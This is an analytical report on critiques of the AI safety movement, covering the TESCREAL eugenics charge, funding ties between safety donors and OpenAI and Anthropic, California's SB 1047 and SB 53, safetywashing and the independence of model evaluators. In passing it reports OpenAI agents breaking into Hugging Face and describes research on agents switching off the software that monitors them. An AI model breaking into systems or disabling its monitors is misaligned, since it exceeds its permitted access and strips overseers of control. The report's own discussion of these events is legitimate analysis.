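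Bender rejects the alliance for a different reason. In a July 2023 post that OODA Loop reprints, she called it ahistorical to describe AI safety and AI ethics as two halves of a split community. She and her co-authors had earlier liked the pause letter's proposal for watermarks but thought the letter's fearmongering drowned it out. In her view, a good rule does less good if its supporters promote it with stories about godlike machines, because lawmakers end up admiring the companies and blaming the machines rather than the people who make them. An ethicist might also object to treating present harms as a risk factor for extinction, because Williams's arrest was wrong whether or not it made extinction more likely.

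A disclosure law would work the same way whatever its supporters believed, so Bender's objection is not a good reason to vote against one. The objection has more force when lawmakers have to decide who does the checking. Bender and her "Stochastic Parrots" co-authors wanted a say for immigrants under automated border surveillance, gig workers and the people who filter a model's worst output. Safety advocates tend to have in mind testers who can find out whether a model will help with a cyberattack, and most of the people Bender and her co-authors listed would never get that job.

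## The charge that the field inherited a harmful ideology

Timnit Gebru and Émile P. Torres, a philosopher and former longtermist, argue that the field of AI safety inherited its goals from eugenics, the attempt to improve humanity by controlling who has children. They make the case in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a paper published in the journal First Monday in April 2024. TESCREAL is their acronym for seven ideologies that they consider parts of one movement.

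The paper is about artificial general intelligence, or AGI, a hypothetical system that could do almost any intellectual task a person can. Gebru and Torres ask why so many researchers treat building one as an obvious goal. They argue that the values behind this goal come from Anglo-American eugenics, and that the eugenicists' racism, ableism and other prejudices remain widespread among people trying to build AGI. They say these people are building systems that harm marginalised groups and centralise power, and using talk of safety to avoid accountability.

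*What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, Truthdig's transcript of a 2023 conversation between the two, explains how they arrived at the acronym. Many of the people they were writing about had ties to several of these groups, and listing the groups each time had made the paper unmanageable.

| Ideology | Central idea | Figure or organisation |
|---|---|---|
| Transhumanism | Technology should radically enhance human bodies and minds | Julian Huxley |
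| Extropianism | An organised form of transhumanism from the early 1990s | Max More's Extropy Institute |
| Singularitarianism | AI will far surpass human intelligence, and people should help this happen | Eliezer Yudkowsky in 2000 |
| Cosmism (modern) | Humans should merge with technology and spread through space | Ben Goertzel |
| Rationalism | People can train themselves to reason and decide better | Yudkowsky's forum LessWrong |
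| Effective altruism | Evidence and calculation show how to do the most good | William MacAskill |
| Longtermism | Effects on the far future should weigh heavily now | Nick Bostrom, MacAskill |

### From eugenics to AGI

Torres divides eugenics into two waves. First-wave eugenicists tried to change populations over many generations by getting some people to have more children and others to have fewer. California alone sterilised more than 20,000 people it considered "feeble minded", according to the University of Fribourg. The second wave began in the 1970s, when genetic engineering made it seem possible to alter individuals directly.

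Huxley, a British biologist, is the link between the first wave of eugenics and transhumanism. He popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957, and the University of Fribourg calls him both an ardent eugenicist and the movement's intellectual father. According to Torres, transhumanists asked why anyone should stop at perfecting humanity when a superior species might be possible. The Extropians took up this idea and discussed AI and mind uploading. In 2007 the computer scientist Ben Goertzel and a collaborator produced what Gebru calls the first book on AGI. She had already noticed eugenicist "undertones" in AI, but Goertzel's hope that AGI would lead to post-humans convinced her that AI and eugenics were directly linked.

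The early part of this history is hard to dispute. The last step is weaker because it relies on what a few founders hoped AGI would do. Modern transhumanists also tend to want enhancement to be a personal choice, whereas California sterilised people without their consent. Torres replies that this "liberal eugenics" would restrict freedom in practice. That could happen if employers came to expect enhancements, but it would still be a different wrong from forced sterilisation.

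### The evidence for a single movement

To turn this history into a charge against today's field, Gebru and Torres need four things to be true:

1. The same people led or moved among the seven groups.
2. The groups share their central ideas.
3. The same donors paid for the groups and for the companies building AGI.
4. The shared ideas still affect what those companies build and whom it harms.

The biographical evidence is good, at least for the leaders. Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence*, took part in the Extropian movement in the 1990s and later helped found longtermism. His Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford shared offices with the Centre for Effective Altruism for years. Yudkowsky welcomed the singularity in 2000, then grew alarmed about it and founded LessWrong. Religion News Service's *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race?* (2026) quotes Sam Altman,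 OpenAI's chief executive, as saying Yudkowsky played a "critical" part in the decision to start the company.

Leaders' biographies are little evidence of what the thousands of people who work for them believe. According to Globaia's summary of the paper, many people working on AI are unaware of how close they are to these ideologies, and not everyone associated with the ideologies holds all of the views. The charge is therefore more believable as an account of who set the field's direction than of what the average engineer or safety researcher thinks.

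Torres relies mainly on the texts to show shared ideas. Bostrom first defined existential risk in transhumanist terms, and a year later he expanded the definition to include utilitarian considerations, which concern the total amount of wellbeing. Longtermists cite an estimate that 10^58 people could live in the future, which makes the 1.3 billion people now in severe poverty seem negligible. Bostrom also described the worst disasters of the past as "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life".

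But Gebru concedes in the Truthdig conversation that the movements behind the last four letters of the acronym do not have to be transhumanist. Torres adds that one can be an effective altruist, or even a longtermist, without being a utilitarian. These concessions weaken the argument, because it connects these movements to eugenics through transhumanism. That connection does not apply to an effective altruist who buys malaria nets and has no wish to transcend humanity.

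Torres argues that the old prejudices survive, pointing out that several leading longtermists have approvingly cited Charles Murray, who is known for his claims about race and intelligence. Torres also cites Peter Singer's 1980s book *Should the Baby Live?*, which defended infanticide for some disabled babies. Disabled people have good reason to object to that book. But Singer reached his view through utilitarian ethics, about two decades before effective altruism existed, and a list of offensive passages cannot show how common such views are in the field.

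The funding evidence is easy to find but hard to interpret. Elon Musk and Peter Thiel put money into DeepMind, Musk helped start OpenAI, and Sam Bankman-Fried invested heavily in Anthropic. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a reading list on the website of Gebru's institute, DAIR, calls Vitalik Buterin's $665 million gift to the Future of Life Institute a "TESCREAL donation". The Future of Life Institute later campaigned for a pause in AI development, so the label covers funding both for building AGI and for pausing it. Google also had obvious commercial reasons to buy DeepMind, as did Microsoft to invest in OpenAI.

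### Effects on research and products

Gebru cites the Kenyan workers who filtered ChatGPT's output as an example of a continuing effect. One said that five months of the work had left him in such a state that he lost his family. She argues that people who expect AGI to save humanity can treat such suffering as a blip on the way to utopia. But a company that wanted cheap labour would have treated these workers just as badly without any theory of the future, and Gebru herself traces present dangers to "very old ideas" such as imperialism and the pursuit of profit.

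The most systematic evidence comes from *Whose Safety?* (Silva 2026), which Silva wrote with Serena Oduro of Data & Society, a research organisation where Torres is an affiliate scholar. Silva used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten conferences based on their titles and abstracts. Safety papers grew from 0.5 percent of accepted papers in 2020 to 6.4 percent in 2025, overtaking ethics papers. Only 8 of the 2,182 safety papers mentioned race, and none named Black or African-diaspora communities. Harms that affect society directly were mentioned in 11 percent of safety papers, compared with 78 percent of ethics papers.

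This confirms that safety researchers rarely study racism, but it is poor evidence that eugenics is the reason. Silva assigned each paper to only one field and defined ethics as research on harms such as discrimination, so a paper mainly about racial bias would count as ethics whoever wrote it. Race is also rarely studied in the rest of machine learning. Of the 254 papers that focused on race, 55 percent appeared at three ethics conferences. The other 114 or so were among 67,582 papers at the machine-learning and language conferences, or about one in 600. At that rate, one would expect three or four safety papers to focus on race, and the sorting rule could easily explain why none did.

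Silva has better evidence about company policy. Most of the safety frameworks that leading AI developers publish set thresholds for dangerous weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, but not for discrimination. NVIDIA and Cohere are exceptions. Under a typical framework, a company would have to act if its model could help someone make a pathogen, but not if the model put Black job applicants at a disadvantage. Laws and other company policies may cover discrimination, but the frameworks show which harms the companies regard as reasons to stop.

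### Whether origins matter

An idea's origin does not settle whether it is true. DAIR's reading list includes an article on how eugenics shaped statistics, but that example weakens DAIR's case. Francis Galton, Karl Pearson and Ronald Fisher, who developed much of modern statistics, were all eugenicists. Gebru relied on statistics in 2018 when she and Joy Buolamwini measured how much more often commercial face-analysis software misjudged darker-skinned women than other people. Galton's beliefs have no bearing on whether the error rates they reported are correct. In the same way, a forecast that AI systems will escape human control may be right or wrong regardless of where the idea came from.

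The origins of an idea matter more when the dispute is about goals. Gebru and Torres ask why researchers treat AGI as worth building, which is partly a historical question, and anyone who wants to fill the galaxy with digital people should expect to be asked where that goal came from. Rejecting the goal still requires an argument against the goal itself. Torres has two, both of which contributed to their leaving longtermism. They found its philosophical foundations weak, and they had read about utopian movements that became violent once any means seemed acceptable.

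Ozy Brennan, a rationalist writer, answers the second argument in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, published in the magazine Asterisk. Brennan argues that moral philosophy is full of repugnant thought experiments and that Torres has found little evidence of longtermists acting on theirs. Large funders such as Open Philanthropy support people alive now as well as future generations. Brennan also thinks the real disagreement is factual, because anyone who believes AI might kill everyone within 30 years will worry about it, whether or not they hold a theory about trillions of unborn people.

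Most of this is persuasive, but Bankman-Fried is a difficult case for it. Brennan notes that effective altruists universally condemned his fraud, and that every large movement contains people who do evil things. But Brennan also says that rationalists and effective altruists are unusual because they act on philosophical conclusions that most ethicists only discuss in the classroom, and admits that the danger comes from this.

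The paper's best argument does not depend on history. In the abstract, reproduced by the Center for Genetics and Society, Gebru and Torres argue that engineers can evaluate a system with a specific application, but nobody can properly test an undefined system like AGI for safety. They therefore want researchers to work on defined tasks. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) cites them and reaches a similar conclusion on scientific and engineering grounds. It recommends setting more specific goals, pursuing several approaches at once and including more disciplines and communities.

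But companies already sell general-purpose models, and someone has to examine them. Testers can check whether a model will help with a cyberattack, but they cannot check everything its users might ask it to do. Gebru and Torres are right about that limit, and many people who fear extinction would agree. According to Brennan, Torres supports a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one, and Yudkowsky wants an indefinite pause.

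### Doomers and accelerationists

The bundle also includes people who oppose each other. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen thinks anyone who delays AI is responsible for the deaths of sick children it could have saved. Yudkowsky thinks that building superintelligence will kill everyone. Andreessen's views are close to effective accelerationism, a movement that wants fast AI development with few rules and that took its name partly to mock effective altruism. Effective accelerationism is not in the acronym, but Torres counts it as part of the bundle.

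Torres told Religion News Service that "family disputes can be vicious" even though the relatives share almost everything else. In Torres's view, both camps want humanity to spread through space and transcend its biology, and they disagree only about timing and danger. Brennan partly agrees, comparing the camps to Republicans and Democrats, who fight constantly but would both seem to a medieval peasant to believe in elections and free speech. The acronym can help outsiders see assumptions that people in Silicon Valley no longer notice.

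The label "TESCREAL" is much less useful for predicting what anyone will do. Brennan told Religion News Service that Andreessen expects AI to change the world about as much as the internet did, while many safety advocates expect extinction or immortality. A legislator who hears that two witnesses are both "TESCREALists" still does not know whether they will support a licensing bill.

*Effective obfuscation*, which the technology writer Molly White published in Citation Needed after OpenAI dismissed and rehired Altman in November 2023, compares effective altruism with effective accelerationism and mentions eugenics only in a footnote. White argues that both assume superhuman AI is close, which leaves little room to discuss present harms, and that both can justify almost anything their followers already want to do. For example, an effective altruist can defend a job at a dubious company as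 earning to give, and an accelerationist can call any rule a threat to lives that AI would save. She sees the £15 million that effective altruists spent on an Oxford manor for conferences and Andreessen's three mansions in Malibu as similar indulgences.

White's account depends on what these philosophies do for rich people now, so the objection about origins does not affect it. But it does not easily explain donors who give away most of what they have. White asks where the former billionaires are who decided that their wealth was indefensible. Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna are still billionaires, but they have given away more than $4 billion, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that these philosophies excuse greed. White allows that some effective altruists give generously and live modestly, and she notes that most people who care about responsible AI belong to neither camp.

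### A researcher outside the bundle

Suppose Coefficient Giving pays the salary of a computer scientist who studies whether AI agents try to switch off the software that monitors them. She took up the subject after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. She worries about people who are alive today and has never thought about settling other galaxies.

Only the point about shared funders clearly applies to her. Gebru might still place her in the bundle, judging by how Gebru treated Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI. People of Color in Tech's *Tech Elite’s AI Ideologies Have Racist Foundations, Say AI Ethicists* (2023) quotes Gebru's tweet that Bengio had decided to "FULLY align himself" with the bundle by writing about "rogue AI" and prominently citing people like Bostrom. Yet in the Truthdig conversation Gebru said that Bengio had come from outside the bundle and had changed his mind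 after talking to Max Tegmark. If worrying about rogue AI and citing people like Bostrom are enough for membership, almost everyone who studies loss of control belongs to the bundle, and membership reveals very little about them.

Torres shows that a person can have this fear without holding the ideology. They told Religion News Service that even in the best outcome of the race for AGI, humanity is "sidelined, marginalized, disempowered and eliminated". The computer scientist could believe the same thing and continue her experiments.

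The charge also cannot show that her results are wrong. Other researchers can test them by repeating the experiment and seeing whether the agents switch off the monitor. Critics can fairly ask why a donor paid for this study and not for one on biased hiring software. The donor's longtermism may well be the reason, and if so, that is an argument for funding the hiring study as well as this one.

Brennan says it is not uncommon for effective altruists to worry about AI without accepting transhumanism, but neither Brennan nor Gebru and Torres offer a survey of how many do. Asking safety researchers about longtermism, space settlement and human enhancement in a survey would be fairly cheap, and it would test the charge better than further biographical work on Bostrom.

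### How others have used the argument

By December 2023, *Views on AI aren't binary -- they're plural* (2023) had described TESCREAL as a challenge to the moral and intellectual legitimacy of alignment, the research field that tries to make AI systems act as people intend. The acronym has since appeared in newspapers and a documentary, and Torres has written a forthcoming entry on it for an Oxford encyclopedia.

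Academic opinion is divided. Seth Lazar, who had joined Alondra Nelson in arguing for a broader kind of AI safety, told Religion News Service that the idea is "highly polemical" and ignores parts of AI's history that do not fit it. He blamed the lack of serious engagement with it on Gebru and Torres's habit of attacking critics on social media. Torres replied that the term is still new, that its use is growing, and that a dangerous and often racist movement is a good reason to be upset.

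Accelerationists also use the comparison with religion. In April 2026 someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the gate of Altman's home, and police arrested a man who had written online about his fear of extinction. Andreessen blamed "proselytizers of an apocalypse cult", though Torres would say that Andreessen shares their faith.

After the Pentagon posted its slogan against effective altruism in September 2026, The New Republic attacked both sides from the left. It mocked the Trump administration for its hostility to "both effectiveness and altruism", and described the fight over AI safety as one between effective altruists and a "techno-fascist right" that partly overlaps with them. Musk and Thiel, for example, have both funded parts of the movement and backed Trump.

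The magazine mainly complains that effective altruism gives rich people moral permission to get richer. It also argues that ranking good causes encourages deference to a chosen elite and contempt for people who rank low. Its example is a programme that spends $10,000 a week helping former prisoners find work. An effective altruist might object that the money could save up to eight lives a week through malaria nets. That number counts only the price of the nets, at the cheapest rate. GiveWell's figures imply a cost of roughly $5,200 a life, which would reduce the number to about two.

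Two lives a week is still a serious argument against the programme, and The New Republic does not really answer it. The magazine finds it distasteful to set groups of patients against one another, such as when a funder must choose between childhood cancers and cancers of old age. But everyone who sets a health budget makes such choices, whether or not they write down the weights. The magazine concedes that either way of counting would be better than the market, which invests more in erectile dysfunction than in endometriosis.

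## The charge that safety money serves the AI industry

Investors, ethicists and people who want AI development halted have all accused the AI safety movement of serving AI companies, but they mean different things by it. Some say safety donors helped build the companies now racing toward powerful AI. Others say the rules safety groups ask for would protect large companies from small competitors. Another complaint is that safety research helps the companies by improving their products or making them look responsible.

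All of these are called industry capture, which means shaping research or regulation to serve the interests of AI companies. Evidence for one is often not evidence for the others, since a donor can help start a company and later support laws that cost it money.

### The OpenAI grant

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $30 million over three years to OpenAI, then a young non-profit. OpenAI had asked about money for safety research, but Open Philanthropy proposed funding the whole organisation and forming a partnership with it. Open Philanthropy's executive director, Holden Karnofsky, would join OpenAI's board and oversee safety and governance with one other board member.

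Open Philanthropy gave its reasons for funding OpenAI in *OpenAI general support* (2017). It wanted to work with an organisation outside universities and government that was trying to build transformative AI, was among the technical leaders and employed top researchers. It thought that if such AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence on events than groups that only studied the risks. It therefore expected most of the benefit to come from the partnership rather than the money. Critics are right that the support for an AI developer was deliberate, because Open Philanthropy chose OpenAI partly for its success in advancing AI.

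The people involved also had close personal ties. Two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Critics know this because Open Philanthropy disclosed it when it announced the grant, but disclosure only lets other people judge a conflict of interest. Karnofsky ran the grantmaker and took the board seat, and Open Philanthropy did not mention anyone with a personal tie stepping back from the decision. In August 2017 it generally stopped publishing such disclosures with its grants and removed most of the old ones, so outsiders have less information about possible conflicts in later years.

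Karnofsky stayed on the board until 2021. He later told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the seat was meant to help with governance "at a crucial early time", in an interview quoted in the Effective Altruism Forum discussion *What did AI safety's specific funding of AGI R&D labs*. During his term OpenAI set up a for-profit arm and took $1 billion from Microsoft. The Amodeis left in late 2020, partly because they thought the company was becoming too commercial, according to Mathews and Goldman's *Anthropic hired president Daniela Amodei's husband* (2025). Moskovitz also fell out with OpenAI's leaders as it became more of a business. If the donors hoped to keep OpenAI focused on safety, they seem to have got little for their $30 million, though nobody knows how it would have behaved without Karnofsky on the board.

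The forum discussion also covers a later promise by OpenAI that might count in the grant's favour. In 2023 the company said it would devote 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then to research on controlling superintelligent AI. One contributor pointed out that the computing power used to train leading models was growing about 4.2 times a year. At that rate, the same allotment would be less than 0.1 percent of OpenAI's computing power by 2027. OpenAI disbanded the team responsible for the research in 2024.

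### Early investors in Anthropic

Safety donors had a larger part in starting Anthropic. Jaan Tallinn led its first large funding round, which raised $124 million in 2021, and Moskovitz also invested, according to Anthropic's announcement. Sam Bankman-Fried led the next round in 2022, and Anthropic listed Tallinn and Bankman-Fried's colleagues Caroline Ellison and Nishad Singh among the investors. FTX put in $500 million, which came from customers' funds according to Protos' *Amazon’s $190B Anthropic stake has links to SBF*. After FTX collapsed, its administrators sold Anthropic shares for $884 million in 2024 to help repay customers.

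Ordinary investors have since put in much more. Protos, a cryptocurrency news site, reports that Amazon valued its holding in Anthropic at about $190 billion in mid-2026. But ordinary investors might have been harder to persuade in 2021, when Amodei said the company would concentrate on research for now. It is fair to say that safety donors helped Anthropic exist in its present form, and they said openly that they hoped this would make AI safer. Whether it did depends on whether a cautious company at the front of the race makes the race less dangerous or simply faster, and the field is divided on that question.

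Moskovitz seems unsure. In November 2026 he told the New York Times that he and Cari Tuna had invested in Anthropic "to promote safety", according to an excerpt in *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Jacobine, 2026). He had also been a non-voting observer on Anthropic's board. By then he was worrying on social media that Anthropic was moving too fast for society to control, while its stock market flotation raised more than $80 billion for the company.

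By the time Karnofsky joined Anthropic in January 2025, he had married its president, Daniela Amodei. Mathews and Goldman report that the company hired him without an announcement and assigned him to its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing serious risks from its models. Transformer reports that he led development of the new version published in February 2026. The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that, in this version, Anthropic dropped its commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it could not show that the risks were under control.

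Karnofsky has said he favours approaches that help companies do more "risk-reducing things that don't slow them down". He may well be right that a company achieves little by stopping alone if its competitors carry on. But his wife's shares in the company are worth billions of dollars, so others have good reason to want somebody else to make that judgement.

### The stake and the pledges

In early 2025 Moskovitz and Tuna moved their Anthropic shares, then worth an estimated $500 million, into a non-profit vehicle. *Meet the millennial Meta cofounder and ex-journalist wife* (Coacci, 2025) describes this as a way to reinvest the returns. According to a video on Dailymotion, Tuna wanted to "dispel any perception of conflict of interest", and neither the couple nor their foundation owns any of OpenAI. Because of the transfer, the couple cannot get richer if Anthropic does well, though their charitable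 budget can still grow.

That budget could now exceed the roughly $7 billion that Coefficient Giving has given away in total. Forbes later put the holding at no more than 0.8 percent of Anthropic, according to Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted*. At the company's $60 billion valuation in early 2025, 0.8 percent was worth $480 million, which fits the earlier estimate. Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, which would make the same share worth $12 billion, although new shares may have reduced the percentage.

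The pledge by Anthropic's seven co-founders to donate 80 percent of their wealth has grown in the same way. In January 2026, Fortune (2026) cited an estimate of $3.7 billion for each founder, which would make the pledges worth a combined $21 billion or so. A few weeks later, Transformer estimated $37.8 billion. The same share of the company would be worth about $150 billion at the IPO price, before dilution. The company has also pledged 5 percent of its shares, according to KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*, and matches employees' donations of stock. If the founders gave 1 percent of their pledged money to AI safety in a year, the field would receive $1.5 billion, nearly three times what its main funders gave in 2025.

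The Next Web's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* warns that the budget for examining AI companies will soon rise and fall with their share prices. A crash would leave less money for scrutiny just when, in its view, scrutiny mattered more. That would be true if a disaster caused by AI agents had set off the crash, but if investors had simply decided that AI was less capable than they thought, there might be less to scrutinise. In either case, the budget would still depend on the companies' share prices. Alexander Berger told Smith that Coefficient Giving is "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation" and lacks other players' personal stakes in the rivalry between the AI companies. This is easier to accept while most of its money still comes from Moskovitz's Facebook fortune.

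### How safety rules could protect large companies

The regulatory version of the charge depends less on who funded whom. In October 2025 David Sacks accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", Axios reported in *Anthropic tries to defuse White House backlash*. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, had made a similar accusation in 2023 against the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, whose warnings he thought would lead to rules that left a few companies in control of AI. Andrew Ng has argued for years that large companies exaggerate the danger to hold back open models, which anyone can download and run.

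Safety rules can burden small companies more than large ones. Suppose a law costs every developer $5 million a year for testing, audits and lawyers. That is 1 percent of revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue, but half for a company with $10 million. Requiring a licence also favours large companies if small ones cannot afford to wait for it. A company that runs a model on its own computers can monitor how people use it and switch it off. A developer can do neither after publishing a model, so a rule requiring such controls may amount to a ban on open models.

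Ng (2026), in *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*, compares this to nuclear power. He writes that oil companies spent years making people afraid of nuclear energy, and that the resulting rules led to millions of early deaths from air pollution. Tuna blames accidents instead, and uses the same comparison to argue for early rules for AI. Both agree that excessive regulation of nuclear power did great harm, but they disagree about whether early rules for AI would prevent similar harm or cause it.

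Ng separates people who sincerely fear extinction, whom he says he respects, from companies that use the fear for profit. This is fairer than Sacks's version, but critics still need to show that companies want safety rules as protection. A rule can help a large company even if everyone who campaigned for it was sincere, and a company can support a good rule for selfish reasons. Looking at how companies responded when legislators proposed such rules helps to establish their motives.

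### Two California bills

Two bills introduced by California state senator Scott Wiener are good tests of this charge. SB 1047 (2024) and SB 53 (2025) both aimed to prevent catastrophes caused by the most powerful models.

| | SB 1047 (2024) | SB 53 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Main duties | Safety plans, a means of shutdown, outside audits, liability for severe harm | Published safety plans, incident reports, protection for whistleblowers |
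| Developers with the heaviest duties | Those spending over $100 million to train a model | Those with large models and over $500 million in yearly revenue |
| Supporters | Lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, Encode, Elon Musk | Anthropic, Encode |
| Opponents | OpenAI, Google, Meta, Andreessen Horowitz, Ng, LeCun | Several technology trade associations |
| Anthropic's position | Asked for changes, then said the benefits probably outweighed the costs | Endorsed it |
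| Outcome | Governor vetoed it | Governor signed it |

The fight over SB 1047 in 2024 is evidence against the claim that OpenAI, Google and Meta wanted safety rules as a barrier against competitors. Groups with safety funding sponsored the bill, and most of the large companies opposed it, as did Ng and LeCun, who had accused those companies of wanting regulation. The bill's cost threshold also exempted nearly every start-up. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it partly because it covered only the largest models, although smaller ones could be just as dangerous. He was objecting that the bill regulated small developers too little, rather than too much.

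The critics' strongest argument against SB 1047 concerns open models. A developer could have been liable for harm done with a modified copy of a model it had released, at least where the changes were inexpensive. Meta, which was then releasing its models openly, had more reason to worry about this than companies that kept their models private. Amendments reduced the problem but did not eliminate it.

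SB 53 is a slightly better example for Sacks, because Anthropic openly supported it. Anthropic already published safety plans of the kind the law requires, which gave it a small commercial advantage over competitors that did not and so had more to change. But the companies that have to catch up are other large ones, with at least $500 million in revenue, so SB 53 does not protect Anthropic from the small open projects Ng has in mind.

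Anthropic's part in SB 1047 suggests a more believable kind of capture. In July 2024 the company asked legislators to drop a proposed state regulator and to limit lawsuits against developers that had not yet caused harm. The legislators largely agreed. A company on good terms with safety advocates can thus get a milder law, perhaps more easily than one that opposes the law outright. This case fits Campos and Schiff's concern that friendship makes donors too gentle with AI companies better than it fits the theory that companies invented the demand for rules.

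### The companies' own proposals in 2026

AI companies have since asked for stricter rules. In June 2026 Amodei proposed that governments should be able to block the release of models that fail safety standards, and that independent auditors should have to test models for dangers such as cyberattacks and loss of human control. Hindustan Times' *Why Anthropic doubled its AI policy funding to $40 million* reports that some of Anthropic's competitors objected that the proposal would slow American development and help China. In September OpenAI, which had opposed SB 1047, also called for mandatory national safety rules. It had reasons other than regulatory capture to change its mind, since its agents had broken into Hugging Face two months earlier and Congress was likely to act anyway.

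Calling for regulation doesn't commit a company to anything until somebody writes the law, so Anthropic's own draft is more informative than its speeches. That autumn, a bill that Anthropic had shared with Congress leaked. It would have overridden large parts of state law, and Mowshowitz, who is sympathetic to strict rules, thought it was not clearly better than passing nothing. Anthropic can sincerely want binding rules and still write them to serve its own interests.

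Nathan Calvin, the general counsel of Encode, publicly criticised Anthropic over the draft, which seemed to him to make it extremely hard for the federal government to block a company from developing or releasing a model. He listed other reasons for doubt, including deals for $500 billion of computing power and the new scaling policy. Amodei answered that Anthropic had, at its own expense, supported SB 53, delayed its Mythos model, refused to sell to companies based in China, backed controls on chip exports and quarrelled with the Department of War. Mowshowitz agrees that these decisions were costly, though he thinks other considerations forced Anthropic to make several of them.

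The costs count against the theory that Anthropic's concern is only marketing, because the company could have gained a reputation for caution at less expense, but they do not show that its bill was good for the public. Calvin's criticism also counts against the view that the donors and the company have a single interest. Tallinn led Anthropic's first big funding round, and his Survival and Flourishing Fund has backed Encode.

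### Safety research that improves the product

Some safety research is useful to AI companies. Reinforcement learning from human feedback is the best-known example. People compare a model's answers, and developers use the comparisons to train the model toward the answers people prefer. Christiano and Dario Amodei helped develop the method in 2017 to make AI systems follow human wishes. Open Philanthropy named them as its advisers that same year. OpenAI later used the method to turn a language model into ChatGPT, a product with hundreds of millions of users.

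The method still has some value for safety, because a model that follows instructions is less likely to cause harm by misunderstanding them. Such a model is also much easier to sell, so companies would probably have paid for the research themselves eventually. A donor who wants to reduce risk as much as possible should look for work that companies have little reason to fund.

In *Safetywashing* (2024), Richard Ren and colleagues examined whether common measures of safety progress were really measures of general ability. They combined the results of dozens of language models on ordinary tests of knowledge and reasoning into one capability score for each model. Then, for each safety benchmark (a standard test for a quality such as truthfulness), they calculated how closely the same models' results correlated with their capability scores.

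Scores on many of the safety benchmarks correlated closely with models' general ability and with the amount of computing used in training. A company could therefore train a larger model, get a higher score and announce an improvement in safety without doing any safety research. Ren and colleagues called this "safetywashing" and recommended that safety researchers choose goals they can measure separately from general ability.

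The 2024 result is now mostly of historical interest because it concerns the models and tests of its time. Testing whether a chatbot repeats common misconceptions reveals little about whether a group of agents will break out of a controlled environment. The correlation is also compatible with real safety gains, since better reasoning might make a model more truthful even if nobody worked on truthfulness specifically. Ren and colleagues did not trace grants, so they did not show that donors had paid for the weaker benchmarks. Several of them worked at the Center for AI Safety, which had received money from Open Philanthropy, so donors' money helped pay for this criticism of the field.

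### Who can check the companies

Companies also benefit from safety research when outside evaluators examine their models, because a favourable report from an independent group is worth more than a company's own. Researchers who study auditing usually worry more about access than about donations. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), by experts advising the state, says that society needs assessments free of commercial and contractual ties to developers. But *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) points out that companies decide who gets access and in what form, and that researchers who probe a model without approval risk losing access or receiving legal threats.

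In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let independent evaluators work inside the companies with privileges like those of employees. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) reports that disagreements over publishing findings already threaten these evaluators' independence, and concludes that independent evaluation still relies on the goodwill of a few companies. An evaluator who cannot publish a damaging result is not independent, even if a donor with no connection to AI pays their entire salary.

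Sacks has told Amodei to "stop pretending METR is independent". METR is the non-profit that tests the leading companies' models and helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in. In September 2026, in a post that drew nearly 5 million views, the writer Kevin Bass alleged a chain from Moskovitz's Anthropic shares to Good Ventures and Coefficient Giving, from them to METR, and from METR back to Anthropic as favourable reviews. Protos reported the accusation without checking it.

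Parts of the chain are accurate. METR gets money from both funders, and Moskovitz confirmed that his foundation owns the Anthropic shares, with "no personal benefit" to him. Berger replied that the shares did not go to Coefficient Giving. Outsiders cannot trace the shares further through Good Ventures' latest available tax return, which lists $10.1 billion in assets but groups private investments into general categories without naming Anthropic.

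Bass most needed to prove the last link, that METR favours Anthropic. To do so, he would have to compare METR's reports on Anthropic's models with its reports on OpenAI's or Google's, or find a mistake that helped Anthropic. METR told Transformer that it takes no money from AI companies, their executives or anyone it works with directly on major decisions about risk, and that it has turned down donations to stay impartial. It also returned $1.25 million that its predecessor had received from FTX's foundation. It accepts free use of the companies' models for testing, which may be unavoidable. Its funding policy is stricter than that of Epoch AI, a research group that accepts payments from large AI companies. The Center for AI Safety has no published policy on donations from the companies' staff.

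Two proposals would make such arguments easier to settle. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends that nobody who leads an audit own shares in the company being audited, and that everyone else involved disclose theirs. It does not propose a complete ban on share ownership because many experts on advanced AI own shares in the companies. It also recommends a waiting period before people move between auditors and the companies they audit. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) likewise says that excluding everyone with a past connection would be impractical. It would give evaluators full control over what they write and forbid payments that depend on the result.

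These rules deal with payments and shareholdings better than with friendship. Karnofsky has acknowledged that many Anthropic employees share social circles with the company's potential reviewers and could become major donors to them. The new scaling policy requires outside reviewers to have no financial interest in Anthropic, but a reviewer who hopes for a future donation from a friend at the company would probably still qualify.

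### Critics who want a pause

Some of the people who most fear extinction from AI also accuse safety funders of being too close to Anthropic. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, a group that campaigns to halt the development of advanced AI, says Coefficient Giving does not fund her group "because they serve Anthropic's interests". A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum predicted that donors from AI companies will be reluctant to "bite the hand that feeds them" and will choose charities that suit the companies. The publication Transformer expects organisations such as PauseAI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute to get little of the new money from these donors.

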